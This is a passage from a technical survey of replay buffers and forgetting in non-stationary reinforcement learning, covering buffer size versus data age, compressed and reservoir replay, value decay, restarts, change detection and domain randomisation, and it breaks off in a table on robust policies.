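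Early studies found problems with both small and large replay buffers. De Bruin and colleagues (2015) trained robot controllers and found that learning could fail when the stored samples didn't cover enough states and actions. Keeping bad attempts helped, but a buffer of recent data loses them as the policy improves. Zhang and Sutton (2017), in *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay*, found that buffers could be too small or too large. Their remedy, combined experience replay, adds the latest transition to every training batch, so the agent uses it immediately. *Advances in Experience Replay* (2018) points out that prioritised replay makes early use of a new transition likely but doesn't guarantee it. Liu and Zou (2017), in *The Effects of Memory Replay in Reinforcement Learning*, also concluded from a mathematical model that too much or too little memory slows learning, and proposed adjusting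 the buffer's size during training.

Wang and Ross (2019) changed only how the agent samples from the buffer. After each episode, the agent makes a series of updates, sampling first from the whole buffer and then from progressively newer data. This order makes updates on old data less likely to overwrite what the agent learned from new data. The agent learned simulated robot tasks faster than it did with uniform sampling.

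These studies didn't separate the amount of stored data from its age. Fedus and colleagues varied the two independently for the Rainbow agent by changing how much new experience it collected per update. The table gives some of the median performance changes relative to the standard settings.

| Age of the oldest policy, in updates | 100,000 transitions | 1 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
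| 25,000 | −31.9% | +16.9% | Not run |
| 250,000 | −70.0% | 0% | +18.3% |
| 2.5 million | −78.1% | −56.8% | +28.7% |

A larger buffer helped at every data age, and newer data usually helped at a given buffer size. The exception was the largest buffer, where the agent with older data did better because of Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games with very rare rewards. Agents that trained only on data from the newest policies didn't seem to find those rewards.

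When only the buffer size is increased, Rainbow's results follow the diagonal, from −31.9% to 0% to +28.7%, so a larger buffer was better even though its data were older. For DQN, going from 1 million to 10 million transitions made almost no difference (+0.1%), whereas Zhang and Sutton found that a larger buffer was harmful.

Fedus and colleagues traced the difference between the agents to $n$-step returns. Instead of one reward and an estimate, the target contains $n$ observed rewards before it bootstraps:

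$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n\max_a Q(s_{t+n},a)$$

Adding these returns to DQN let it benefit from a larger buffer, and Rainbow stopped benefiting without them. This is odd because the intermediate rewards reflect an old policy's choices, and the method doesn't correct for that. Part of the explanation is that targets with more observed rewards vary more, and a larger buffer makes the data behind them more stable. Making the games less random reduced the gain from a larger buffer but didn't eliminate it.

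### Endpoint Replay: compressing recent history

Panahi, Ashrafi, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint Replay*, use $n$-step returns to get most of the benefit of a million transitions from far fewer. Their Atari agent works as follows:

1. It puts new transitions in a recency buffer of 10,000 and trains on them in the usual way.
2. When ten consecutive transitions have left that buffer, it merges them into one jump, which records the first state and action, the discounted sum of the ten rewards, and the state and action ten steps later.
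3. It stores up to 90,000 jumps in a second buffer. Each begins where the previous one ended, and a jump is shorter if the episode ends early.
4. It builds each batch of 32 from 28 recent transitions and four jumps.

The two buffers together cover about 910,000 steps. With this sampling ratio, the agent uses each transition an average of seven times while it is recent and each jump an average of about ten times, close to the eight uses in a standard buffer.

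The chain matters because of bootstrapping, in which the agent updates a state's value using its estimate for the next state. If the agent keeps only every tenth ordinary transition, it discards the ones that would have trained those estimates. Panahi and colleagues call targets that rely on such untrained estimates unanchored. When they trained networks on about 100 of 1,000 transitions, the estimates at the untrained states diverged. With the same number of chained jumps, the network learned the correct values, because each jump ends where another jump in the training data starts.

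Jumps create another bias. The ten rewards come from an older and probably worse policy, so they tend to understate what the agent could now earn. Panahi and colleagues counter this with an expectile loss, which weights errors by their direction:

$$\ell_\tau(\delta) = \begin{cases}\tau\,\delta^2 & \text{if } \delta > 0\\ (1-\tau)\,\delta^2 & \text{if } \delta < 0\end{cases}$$

Here $\delta$ is the target minus the estimate, and they set $\tau$ to 0.7. If half the targets are 0 and half are 10, ordinary squared error gives an estimate of 5 and this loss gives 7. The higher estimate is useful if the targets differ because some choices were better than others, but misleading if they differ because of luck. An action that returns −10 nine times in ten and 100 otherwise is worth 1 on average, but this loss gives an estimate of about 12.6, which ranks it above an action that always returns 5.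 Panahi and colleagues therefore say that the method doesn't suit highly random environments.

They tested it on 12 Atari games with ten runs each. With a tenth of the usual storage, it beat an ordinary recency buffer of the same size in 82 of 120 paired runs. Compared with a full buffer of a million transitions, it did better in six games, tied in one and did slightly worse in five. With a fiftieth of the storage, it still beat the equal-sized buffer in 80 of 120 pairs but did slightly worse than the full buffer overall. The chain contributed most, since at a tenth of the storage the full method beat a version with isolated transitions in 109 of 120 pairs and a version without the expectile loss in 79.

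All these games have fixed rules. The method compresses a recency buffer without extending it, so experience from a regime that ended more than about 910,000 steps ago is no longer stored. It therefore saves memory but can't be expected to prevent forgetting over a long sequence of tasks.

### WMAR and ARROW: keeping a sample of everything

An agent that needs experience from old regimes has to reserve part of its storage for it. Yang, Kuhlmann and Kowadlo did this in *Augmenting Replay in World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with WMAR, a version of DreamerV3. WMAR has a recency buffer of about 262,000 observations and a reservoir of the same size, and it draws each training batch from one or the other with equal probability. It stores experience in pieces of 512 steps, because a small buffer filled with whole episodes might hold too few different episodes.

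Panahi and colleagues list WMAR among the designs exposed to unanchored targets. This objection seems weak because WMAR stores long runs of consecutive steps, and DreamerV3 trains its value function on imagined experience. A reservoir of single transitions did perform poorly in Panahi and colleagues' Atari tests.

*ARROW* (Alyahya, Al Siyabi and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests of this two-buffer design. Both studies compare the design with DreamerV3 using a recency buffer of the same total size. Scores run from 0 for random play to 1 for an agent trained only on the task being scored. Forgetting is again the average drop in score by the end of the task sequence. Forward transfer compares an agent's scores while it trains on a task with those of an agent that learns only that task, so a negative value means slower learning.

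| Test | Forgetting, two buffers | Forgetting, recency only | Forward transfer, two buffers | Forward transfer, recency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Atari games (WMAR) | 0.07 | 0.67 | −0.39 | 1.05 |
| Six Atari games (ARROW) | 0.12 | 2.26 | −0.19 | 0.61 |
| The same six in reverse (ARROW) | 0.26 | 0.89 | −0.09 | −0.30 |
| Four CoinRun variants (WMAR) | −0.08 | −0.02 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Six CoinRun variants (ARROW) | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.50 |

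The recency-only agent lost nearly everything it had learned about earlier Atari games. Its forgetting score can exceed 1 because it sometimes played far better than the single-task agent before it forgot. Agents that retained earlier games often learned more slowly, though not when the order of the games was reversed.

The CoinRun tasks are versions of one platform game that look different but share most of their mechanics, so training on one helps with the others. When tasks are this similar, less forgetting doesn't reliably produce a better agent. The recency-only agent forgot more than ARROW but had a higher average score after training on all six variants, 0.85 to 0.67. It also reached the same performance threshold in 0.49 million frames, while ARROW needed 1.64 million. When the order of the tasks was reversed, ARROW finished with the higher score, 1.12 to 0.89.

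ARROW's advantage over DreamerV3 was clearest when Atari games were repeated. In a test that ran through the six games twice, ARROW's score on a game had fallen by 0.08 just before the game returned, while DreamerV3's had fallen by 1.12. ARROW finished with an average of 0.69 and DreamerV3 with 0.01.

Giving more space to the reservoir generally reduced forgetting and slowed new learning. When the reservoir had a quarter, half and three-quarters of the storage, forgetting in the six Atari games was 0.34, 0.12 and 0.02, and forward transfer was −0.09, −0.19 and −0.47. But the smallest reservoir had the highest final average, 1.26, with large differences between runs. Alyahya and colleagues conclude that having both buffers matters more than the exact split.

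Capacity is limited however the buffer is split. WMAR's reservoir holds 512 pieces, which is 128 per task after four equally long tasks and about five per task after a hundred. A brief regime gets even fewer.

### Changing the loss on old samples

WMAR uses old data only to train the world model, on the assumption that an accurate model will keep the policy good. Nijjer found that the policy can forget even when the model doesn't. Nijjer's remedy, dream rehearsal, keeps the stored data and changes the loss. After every 2,000 steps on a new task, the agent imagines 15 steps from stored states of each earlier task. It scores these imagined attempts and trains the policy to imitate the best quarter.

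On the task that the agent forgot with ordinary replay, dream rehearsal raised the average final return from 0.37 to 0.82. A simpler method, closer to CLEAR's cloning, trained the agent to imitate successful real episodes from the buffer and reached 0.68. With dream rehearsal, the agent also retained all eight tasks of a longer sequence in each of three runs.

An early version of the scoring kept counting predicted value after an imagined episode had ended, and in one task 10% to 38% of the attempts the method imitated had walked into lava. The corrected version stops counting when the episode ends and ranks attempts that reach a reward above those that are only predicted to do well. The tasks are small grid puzzles, so it is still unknown how useful the method is for larger agents.

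### Memory and computing costs

Memory is often the larger burden. At one byte per colour value, the 524,288 images of 64×64 pixels that WMAR and ARROW store take about 6.4 gigabytes. At the same image size, CLEAR's smallest tested buffer would take about 61 gigabytes and its largest about 5.5 terabytes. Alyahya and colleagues left CLEAR out of their comparison because their buffer was roughly a tenth the size of the smallest one tested with CLEAR, so their method and CLEAR have not been compared at equal memory.

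Endpoint Replay reduces memory use by less than it reduces the number of stored transitions. An Atari observation consists of four consecutive frames, and a standard buffer can store each frame once because neighbouring observations overlap. States ten steps apart share no frames, so each needs four of its own. By this count, the version with 100,000 transitions needs about 370,000 frames, compared with a million for the standard buffer. That saves 63% of the memory, although the version stores 90% fewer transitions. The version with 20,000 transitions needs about 50,000 frames, a saving of 95%.

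Replay needn't add much computation, because old samples can replace new ones in a batch of the same size. WMAR ran each sequence of tasks within a day on a single GPU. Dream rehearsal does add about 15% more computation with four tasks, and this increase grows in proportion to the number of earlier tasks.

### What replay cannot repair

Old data can become false if the rules change while the observations stay the same, and off-policy corrections don't fix this. Most of these tests don't include this serious problem. The Atari games and CoinRun variants look different from one another, so a network can learn a separate response to each, and old data seldom conflicts with new data.

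CLEAR's importance weights, for example, compare only the probabilities of actions under two policies. Correcting for changed dynamics would also require the ratio

$$\frac{p_{\text{now}}(s'|s,a)}{p_{\text{old}}(s'|s,a)}$$

which the agent doesn't know. Even that ratio would leave an outdated reward in place.

The share of old data that protects an agent against forgetting can also stop it from adapting. Suppose the bridge has just closed, the taxi can't observe this, and its buffer contains only trips from when the bridge was open. Suppose also that its value estimates are averages over its training data. If half of that data is replayed, the taxi values the motorway and the back streets at 6 each and the ring road at 7.5. It therefore takes the ring road and earns 7 a trip, when the back streets would earn it 9. If only a quarter is replayed, it values the back streets at 7.5 and the ring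 road at 7.25, so it takes the back streets.

Cloning losses can make this worse by rewarding the agent for repeating choices that used to be right. Rolnick and colleagues say that algorithms may need to forget selectively in such cases, for example when the available actions change during training. One approach, which Alyahya and colleagues attribute to Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2023), removes stored samples close to newly observed states rather than the oldest samples. If the reward changes in one room, the agent replaces its records of that room and keeps the rest. But if the old reward later returns, the agent will have deleted records that are useful again.

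## Permanent and recurring change: when discarding old data pays

Deleting outdated data speeds up learning after a lasting change, but the agent loses useful data if the old conditions return. In experiments from September 2026, Yang and colleagues measured both effects on the same simulated robot by halving its motors' strength. Deleting old data worked better when the loss was permanent, while keeping everything worked better when the strength came and went.

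### A robot with weakened motors

Walker, a two-legged robot, learns with DreamerV3 and can earn a return of up to 1,000 per episode. One agent trains on its full history and another on a recency window of 10,000 transitions, or about 20 episodes. Both start from the same saved network and data.

After 40,000 frames of simulation, one of three changes occurs: the motors permanently drop to half strength, one motor permanently fails, or all the motors begin alternating between half and full strength every 20,000 frames. In a fourth condition, nothing changes. The score is the average return over the next 90,000 frames. The table gives means and standard errors over five runs, and includes WMAR, which trains partly on a sample of the whole history.

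| Change | Full history | Newest 10,000 | WMAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half strength, permanent | 177 ± 21 | 323 ± 30 | 387 ± 27 |
| One motor fails, permanent | 232 ± 40 | 404 ± 34 | 418 ± 28 |
| Half and full strength alternate | 481 ± 17 | 290 ± 19 | 484 ± 24 |
| No change | 936 ± 3 | 735 ± 27 | 816 ± 22 |

After both permanent changes, the window raised the return by about three-quarters or more. When the strength alternated, it lowered the return by 40%.

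The timing explains part of that loss. Each transition covers two frames, so the window spans 20,000 frames, exactly as long as one regime. Right after the motors switch, the whole window comes from the previous regime. Averaged over time, about half of the window is stale, roughly the same share as in the full history, so the agent discards most of its data without increasing the share that is current.

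The small window also lost 201 points when nothing changed, slightly more than the 191 it lost when the strength alternated. Part of the loss under recurrence may therefore come from training on so little data, whichever regime the data come from.

WMAR had the highest average in all three conditions with a change, although its leads over the window after motor failure and over the full history under recurrence are too small to mean much. It lost 120 points when nothing changed. On this robot, keeping some old data alongside the new was safer than keeping only recent data or keeping all of it.

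### How well age identifies stale data

A recency window uses age as a stand-in for staleness. Yang and colleagues measure how good a stand-in it is with the age-staleness AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen stale transition is older than a randomly chosen fresh one:

$$\text{AUC} = \Pr[\text{age}_{\text{stale}} > \text{age}_{\text{fresh}}] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr[\text{age}_{\text{stale}} = \text{age}_{\text{fresh}}]$$

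After a single permanent change, every stale transition is older than every fresh one, so the AUC is 1. Suppose instead that the buffer holds equal amounts of data from full strength, then half strength, then full strength again, which is the current regime. The stale half-strength data are older than half of the fresh data and newer than the other half, so the AUC is 0.5, and age identifies stale data no better than chance. In the alternating condition above, the AUC averaged 0.54.

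Yang and colleagues then varied how often full strength returned. As the average AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.53, the window's advantage over the full history went from +146 to −287. At an AUC of 0.87 it was −19 ± 14, too close to zero to show which did better. But more frequent switching also gives the agent less time to learn in each regime, and the experiment can't separate this from the AUC's effect. Doubling the window to 20,000 transitions reduced its loss at every switching rate they tried.

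Whether discarding old data helps also depends on the size of the change. With a permanent loss of 10% or 30% of motor strength, training on the full history still worked better than training on a window of recent data. The window scored 154 points worse at a 40% loss and 68 points better at a 50% loss. At a 70% loss, every agent scored so badly that the comparison is not very informative.

These last two figures come from a second set of runs with newly trained starting networks. In the first set, the window's advantage was 146 for the same 50% loss. The window had an advantage in both sets, but with five runs in each, the size of the benefit is uncertain.

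### What to keep after the change

The window might help only because a smaller buffer lets the agent concentrate on fewer examples. To test this, Yang and colleagues gave another agent a reservoir buffer of the same size. They gave a third agent a full history, which they cleared once, at the first change. These runs also used the second set of starting networks.

| Data available for training | Half strength, permanent | Strength alternates |
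|---|---|---|
| Full history | 220 ± 21 | 487 ± 19 |
| Newest 10,000 | 288 ± 22 | 287 ± 12 |
| Reservoir of 10,000 | 128 ± 14 | 249 ± 14 |
| Everything since the first change | 425 ± 66 | 312 ± 38 |

The reservoir did worst in both conditions, so a small buffer alone can't explain the benefit. The benefit after the permanent change came from removing the stale data, and clearing them once helped far more than a permanent window. This agrees with the earlier estimation model, in which a window's small sample keeps adding error long after the stale data have gone. When the strength alternated, the single clearing still lowered the score by 175 points, and the score fell in all five runs. This agent could build up its history again, so a permanently small buffer can't fully explain the loss under recurrence.

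Clearing the buffer once requires knowing when the change happened, and in these runs the experimenters supplied that time. They also tried a method that doesn't need it, which gives less weight to transitions that the current model predicts badly. This method scored close to training on the full history in every condition, possibly because a model trained on stale data predicts those data well, so the method doesn't reduce their weight.

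In other settings, discarding old data hurt under recurring change more consistently than it helped after permanent change. On Cheetah, a simulated running robot, the window gained 184 points after a motor failed and lost 126 when motor strength alternated. WMAR did less well on Cheetah than on Walker, gaining 111 and losing 42. With TD-MPC2, another algorithm that learns a model of its environment, the window lost 123 points under recurring change but gained only 8 ± 15 after damage. TD-MPC2 with its full history still scored near 800 with a broken motor, compared with 232 for DreamerV3, so it had little room to improve.

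Yang and colleagues also tested two disturbances from a published benchmark of real-world difficulties. The window lowered the score by 222 points when the damping in Walker's joints, which resists their motion, followed a cycle. It raised the score by 94 ± 58 points when the ground steadily became more slippery, though that gain could be chance. All these results come from simulation, with five runs per condition.

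### Forgetting values instead of data

An agent can keep its buffer and forget the conclusions it drew from it. Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Space-Sampled Value Decay*, propose a method for machines that wear out gradually, where the agent has one machine to learn on and no signal that anything has changed. Alongside its normal learning, the agent repeatedly picks a random state $s'$ and moves the value of every action there slightly towards a baseline $b$:

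$$Q(s',a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s',a) + \eta\, b$$

New experience quickly corrects the decay in states that the agent visits, while values in other states drift towards the baseline. At $\eta = 0.015$, a setting used on several of the tasks, a value moves halfway to the baseline after about 46 of these updates. With neural networks, the method adds a second loss that pulls the outputs towards the baseline.

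The paper's theory shows when this kind of forgetting is worthwhile. Suppose the agent last updated a value $\tau$ steps ago with an error of $\varepsilon$, the true value moves by at most $\Delta$ per step, and the baseline is now a distance $D$ from the truth. After $\tau$ decay updates, the error is at most

$$\left(1-(1-\eta)^\tau\right) D + (1-\eta)^\tau\left(\varepsilon + \Delta\tau\right)$$

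This is a weighted average of the baseline's error and the old estimate's possible error, so the bound is lowest when all the weight is on the smaller one, which means the agent should either keep the old estimate unchanged or erase it completely. If the taxi's estimate for an unused route was exact when last updated, the route's earnings can drift by up to 0.1 per trip, and the baseline is off by 4, the taxi should keep its estimate for 40 trips and then erase it. In practice these quantities are unknown, so Störck and colleagues use gradual decay as a compromise.

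The term $\Delta\tau$ also assumes that the true value keeps moving away from its past values. If the earnings on a route alternate between 10 and 2, an old estimate of 10 is off by at most 8, however old it is. The bound doesn't include this limit, so following it means discarding too much old data when regimes recur.

Störck and colleagues added the decay to DQN and SAC and tested it on six tasks with ten runs each. The table shows the average return over all of training. PPO, the on-policy method from the parking experiment, stores no old data.

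| Task and change | DQN or SAC | With value decay | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole, pushes weaken | 98.9 | 394.3 | 475.5 |
| Balancing a pendulum, cart gets lighter | 945.0 | 984.1 | 860.1 |
| Driving up a hill, engine weakens | −187.3 | −177.3 | −147.8 |
| Landing, target pad switches (continuous controls) | −25.7 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Landing, target pad switches (discrete controls) | −280.6 | 14.3 | 24.1 |
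| Picking a box, correct box switches | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.1 |

The decay improved on the basic algorithm in every task and had the best average rank of the six methods in the study. PPO, which throws its data away, was close behind, and the difference in rank was not statistically significant. However, PPO failed to learn the box task.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from forgetting outdated values. When the tasks did not change, the decay still improved results on all of them except the box task, where it made no difference. On the hill task, each step gives a reward of -1, so no true value can be positive, yet ordinary DQN came to assign large positive values to states near the goal. The decay kept such errors small, which would help in any environment.

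The method has to generate plausible random states, which is easy for a few joint angles but hard for camera images. It also doesn't change the replay buffer, so the agent can relearn the old values from stale transitions.

### Restarting only when and where it helps

A more drastic way to forget is to restart learning. Mao and colleagues' restarting Q-learning does this on a fixed schedule, each time resetting every value to the highest possible return so that the agent tries everything again. Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, argue that these restarts erase too much and often happen when the current policy is still fine. They propose three alternatives.

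A partial restart raises each value only as far as the environment could have moved it. If rewards and transition probabilities have changed by at most $\Delta_r$ and $\Delta_p$ in total, the best achievable value of an action has changed by at most

$$\Delta_r + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_p\, Q_{\max}$$

where $Q_{\max}$ is the largest optimal value at a later step, taken from whichever of the two environments gives the smaller figure. In an episode of five steps with rewards of up to 1, a full restart sets the first step's values to 5. If the agent has learned a value of 1, and only the rewards have changed, by at most 0.5 in total, a partial restart sets it to 1.5. The agent then has far less to unlearn. But it has to know the variation budgets, and a cautious guess that is much too high turns the partial restart back into a full one.

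An adaptive restart chooses the moment by comparing expected rewards. The agent records how many episodes it needed to learn the task at the start and uses that number as its unit of time. Let $r_L$ be the reward it earned during that first unit, $r_B$ the most it has earned in any unit, and $r_C$ what it earned in the latest one. With $n$ units left in the run, it restarts if

$$n\, r_C < r_L + (n-1)\, r_B$$

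The left side is the reward from carrying on, and the right side is the reward from spending one unit on relearning and the rest at the best level so far. Suppose the taxi needs 20 trips to learn a route, earns 3 per trip while learning and 10 afterwards, and currently earns 8 on the ring road. Then $r_L$ is 60, $r_B$ is 200 and $r_C$ is 160, so restarting gives more reward if $n$ is above 3.5 units, or 70 trips, the same break-even point found earlier for this taxi.

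The rule assumes that the agent can regain its best past reward. If permanent damage makes this impossible, the rule overestimates the benefit of restarting. The rule also responds only to falling reward. If a new bridge makes another route better without changing the taxi's current route, $r_C$ stays the same and the taxi never searches for the better route. Nonaka and colleagues acknowledge this second weakness and suggest combining the rule with occasional scheduled restarts.

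The third method, the selective restart, changes only some of the values. The agent compares an action's latest learning target with the one from its previous visit. If the difference is smaller than the bound used for partial restarts, the agent moves the values along the path that led to that action in the same direction as the target changed.

The study tested these ideas on two small problems, with five runs each. Partial and adaptive restarts together cut dynamic regret by 74% compared with scheduled restarts in a randomly generated environment, and by 45% in a maze-like problem with rare rewards and sudden changes. Selective restarts cut it by 91% in the maze-like problem. That figure overstates their benefit, because they ran on a different, faster base algorithm, and the study doesn't report how that algorithm performs without restarts. After thousands of episodes, the agent with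 selective restarts also began to drift from the best policy. The size of its adjustments still has no theoretical justification.

### Tuning the window during the run

All these methods have a setting that depends on how fast the environment changes, such as the window length, the decay rate or the variation budget. In Cheung and colleagues' bandit-over-reinforcement-learning method, the agent learns this setting by trial and error. The method divides the run into blocks of equal length. At the start of each block, a bandit algorithm picks a window length and an amount of extra optimism from a list, and the windowed learner starts afresh. The bandit algorithm then uses the block's total reward to evaluate its choice. It must be a type that can handle an adversary that reacts to its earlier choices, because each block begins in the state where the previous one ended.

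With the tuner, the regret bound has the same order as if the agent had known the variation budget. A fixed window chosen without reference to the budget gives a bound that grows in proportion to the budget. In a run of a million steps, that bound becomes useless once the budget passes about 32. The tuner avoids this and can find a good window length, but it restarts in every block and carries no data over, so the agent can't reuse what it learned about a regime several blocks ago.

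Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, criticise the extra reward lost in learning which setting is best, and propose MASTER, which doesn't try to learn this. It runs copies of an ordinary learner for different lengths of time. In a block of 1,024 steps, one copy covers the whole block, and shorter copies start at random within it. For example, the block has 64 possible slots for a 16-step copy, and with a typical base algorithm each slot has a one-in-eight chance of getting one. At every step the agent follows and updates only the shortest copy then running, while the longer ones pause. Short copies can reveal large changes quickly, and long copies can reveal small ones.

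Each copy also produces an optimistic estimate of the best reward available, and two tests compare these estimates with the rewards the agent receives. If a copy finishes with rewards well above an earlier estimate, the environment has improved. If the rewards in the block so far fall well short of the estimates, it has got worse. Either result triggers a restart. The first test detects improvements, which Nonaka and colleagues' adaptive rule misses.

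In theory the result is excellent. For a run of $T$ steps with $L$ regimes and a total variation of $\Delta$, the regret is at most of order

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{LT},\ \Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3} + \sqrt{T}\right\}$$

without knowledge of $L$ or $\Delta$. With ten regimes in a million steps, $\sqrt{LT}$ is about 3,200. According to Wei and Luo, fixed windows, regular restarts and steady discounting achieve $L^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ at best, or about 21,500, even when the designer knows $L$.

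These figures omit constants and logarithms that turn out to be decisive. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2024) includes them. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so neither test can measure a gap larger than 1, but in a run of 100,000 steps the easier test requires a gap of at least 11.5. Both tests can work only in runs of at least 1.24 billion steps, and the regret bound exceeds the total available reward until about 400 trillion steps.

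Gerogiannis and colleagues confirmed this with simulated five-armed bandits. Across 4,000 runs per condition, each 100,000 steps long, MASTER never detected a change. It performed much like an agent that restarts at random in 5% of steps.

### Detecting a change

The agents that did best in those bandit tests used change-point detection. The detector tests every way of splitting the data since the last restart into an earlier and a later part, checking whether two separate averages fit the data much better than one. If they do, the agent restarts. When ten changes shifted average rewards by 0.1 to 0.4, a leading detector flagged 8.3 changes per run. When the changes were harder to detect, with the worst arm becoming the best by a margin of 0.005 to 0.05, it flagged 1.2.

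The method also forced the agent to try neglected arms occasionally, because an agent can't detect a change in an arm it never pulls. Two simpler versions without forced trials did even better in the tests with larger changes.

A small change can be worth acting on before anyone can detect it. In the earlier example with 900 old observations and 100 new ones, discarding the old data helped once the change exceeded 0.105, which is exactly one standard error of the difference between the two averages. A common threshold for detecting a change is three standard errors, or 0.32 here. For changes between 0.105 and 0.32, the agent would do better to discard the old data but can't yet tell the change from noise. If it lowers the threshold to one standard error, it will raise a false alarm in about a third of cases where nothing has changed.

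Smooth drift causes a more basic problem, because it has no change point to find. Suppose the quantity of interest moves by 0.0001 per observation, and each observation has a standard deviation of 1. The means of two neighbouring groups of observations differ by three standard errors only when each group contains about 1,200 observations. By then the quantity has moved by 0.24. If the agent restarts, its new data immediately start to become outdated, and it has to wait just as long for the next alarm.

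A sliding window copes better with drift because it works without an estimate of when the change happened. Iten and colleagues' agents with a window or regular resets kept up with a gradual loss of motor power without detecting it, though the designers had to choose the window's length. With any method, regret still grows in proportion to time if the drift never slows down. Gerogiannis and colleagues point out that regret can grow more slowly than this when changes are sudden, provided that the stretches between them get long enough as the run is extended.

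### From detection to a decision

Yang and colleagues built a selector that goes one step further and decides whether to discard old data. It uses only measurements that a real robot would have. For each episode and joint, it estimates how strongly the joint responds to commands:

$$K = \frac{\sum_t (v_{t+1}-v_t)\,a_t}{\sum_t a_t^2 + \epsilon}$$

Here $v$ is the joint's speed, $a$ the command, and $\epsilon$ a small constant that prevents division by zero. If a command of 1 used to add 0.4 to the joint's speed and now adds 0.2, $K$ falls by half. A change-point method divides the series of $K$ values into segments, and the selector labels a segment stale if it differs from the latest one by more than three standard errors. From these labels, the selector estimates the age-staleness AUC and the size of the change. It uses the recency window only if the AUC is at least 0.87 and the response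 has fallen by at least 40%.

The selector picked the strategy that had done better in 19 of 24 recorded training histories, but a rule that always kept all the data could have matched that score. The window had done better in all five histories in which the motors permanently lost half their strength, and the selector chose it in three of them. Always keeping the data would have been wrong in those five but could have been right in the other 19. Yang and colleagues set the thresholds using the same robot, and some of the correct decisions to keep old data came from underestimating the size of the change.

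With permanently weakened motors, the selector dated the change to within one episode in all five runs, but two of the runs still failed. In one, it estimated the loss of strength at 36% instead of 50%, and its estimate of the AUC was also too low. In the other, the estimated size of the change passed the threshold, but the selector estimated the AUC at 0.47 when the true value was 1. The measured response also depends on how the robot moves, so $K$ can drift when the motors haven't changed, and the method then detects regimes that don't exist.

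The selector also divides up the series only after the run has ended, whereas a robot has to decide during the run. Even perfect estimates would not be enough then, because a permanent loss and the first half of a cycle produce identical data when the motors first drop to half strength. In both cases every stale transition is older than every fresh one, so the AUC is 1, and the size of the change is the same. The right decision still depends on what happens next, since clearing the buffer at that moment gained 205 points if the loss was permanent and lost 175 if full strength came back.

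On these figures, clearing the old data is better if the probability that the earlier regime returns is below 54%. That threshold is specific to this robot and this length of run, but any such decision requires an estimate of this probability. The size of the change doesn't provide one, but its cause may. A worn bearing doesn't repair itself, while a robot that has picked up a load will probably put it down. Earlier regimes that ended and came back also provide some evidence, but the agent has no such history at the first change.

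An agent may know that a change will come without knowing when. Lee, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Pausing Policy Learning in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning*, describe a system that recommends one of two items and expects the user's preference to switch once, at an unknown time. The system loses reward if it changes its recommendations before the switch or too long after it. Their agent forecasts future action values from past estimates and pauses its updates part of the time. In three test environments, forecasting earned more reward on average than reacting to changes after they happened, and some pausing earned more than constant updating. But their bound on the forecast error grows with the amount of change still to come, which past data may not reveal.

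An agent with enough memory can reduce the risk of losing useful data by keeping old data in storage after a change but not sampling them for training. If the old regime returns, the agent can train on them again. It would still have to detect the return. Yang and colleagues' detector found the first permanent change quickly but sometimes missed the later switches when the motors alternated.

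## Learning one policy for every period

Whether to discard old data depends on whether an earlier regime will return, which the agent often can't know. A designer can avoid this decision by training one policy for all the regimes. Such a policy can either ignore the current regime or infer it and adapt, and this choice largely determines how much reward the policy can earn.

### Three kinds of time-invariant policy

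A compromise policy behaves the same way in every regime and maximises average reward over the regimes it trained on. The taxi's ring road was an example. A robust policy also ignores the regime, but it trains on a wide range of conditions so that it performs acceptably in any of them. A context-conditioned policy observes the regime, or infers it from recent experience, and acts differently in each one.

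In a hypothetical example, two regimes alternate, each lasting $K$ episodes. Action A gives a reward of 1 in the first regime and 0 in the second, action B does the reverse, and a safe action always gives 0.7. The safe action is the best fixed choice, since always taking A or always taking B averages 0.5.

A recent-data learner that gets no reward for $L$ episodes after each switch, and a reward of 1 per episode after that, averages $1 - L/K$ per episode. It beats the safe action only if $L/K$ is below 0.3. The table uses $L = 6$. The policy with memory repeats its last action if it gave a reward of 1, and otherwise switches from A to B or from B to A.

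| Episodes per regime | Recent-data learner | Safe action | Fixed policy with memory | Fixed policy that sees the regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 1 |

One policy can therefore be optimal in every regime only if the same behaviour is best in all of them, or if observation or memory reveals the regime soon enough to act on it. Whether it does depends on how predictable the changes are as well as how fast they come. If the regime changes at random between episodes, memory doesn't help and the safe action is best. If the regime alternates every episode, a policy that remembers the last one can predict the next and get a reward of 1 every time.

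The agent's choices also affect what it can find out. It can identify the regime by taking A or B, because their rewards differ between regimes. The safe action gives a reward of 0.7 in both, so an agent that always takes it will never discover that it could get a higher reward.

Compromise and robust policies can differ when one regime is more common. If the first regime holds 90% of the time, always taking A earns an average reward of 0.9 and is the best compromise, although it earns nothing in the second regime. A designer who cares most about the worst case would still choose the safe action.

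### Training across many conditions

Domain randomisation is a common way to train robust policies for robots. In a simulator, the designer draws new physical conditions $\xi$ for each episode, such as friction, mass or motor strength, and trains one policy to maximise the average return:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\left[J(\pi_\theta;\xi)\right]$$

The designer chooses the distribution $p(\xi)$ and hopes it covers the conditions the robot will meet. If the robot's motors later weaken to a level the distribution covers, the policy needs no retraining because it was already trained with motors that weak.

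The drawback of using one policy for every period is that it has to be cautious. As a calculated example, suppose a robot runs at speed $v$ and earns a reward of $v$, but falls and earns nothing if $v$ exceeds the grip of the ground. The robot can't tell how much grip there is. The designer draws the grip uniformly from a range centred on 1, so a robot that knew the grip would run as fast as it allowed and earn 1 on average.

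| Range of grip in training | Best fixed speed | Conditions in which it falls | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.90 | None | 0.90 |
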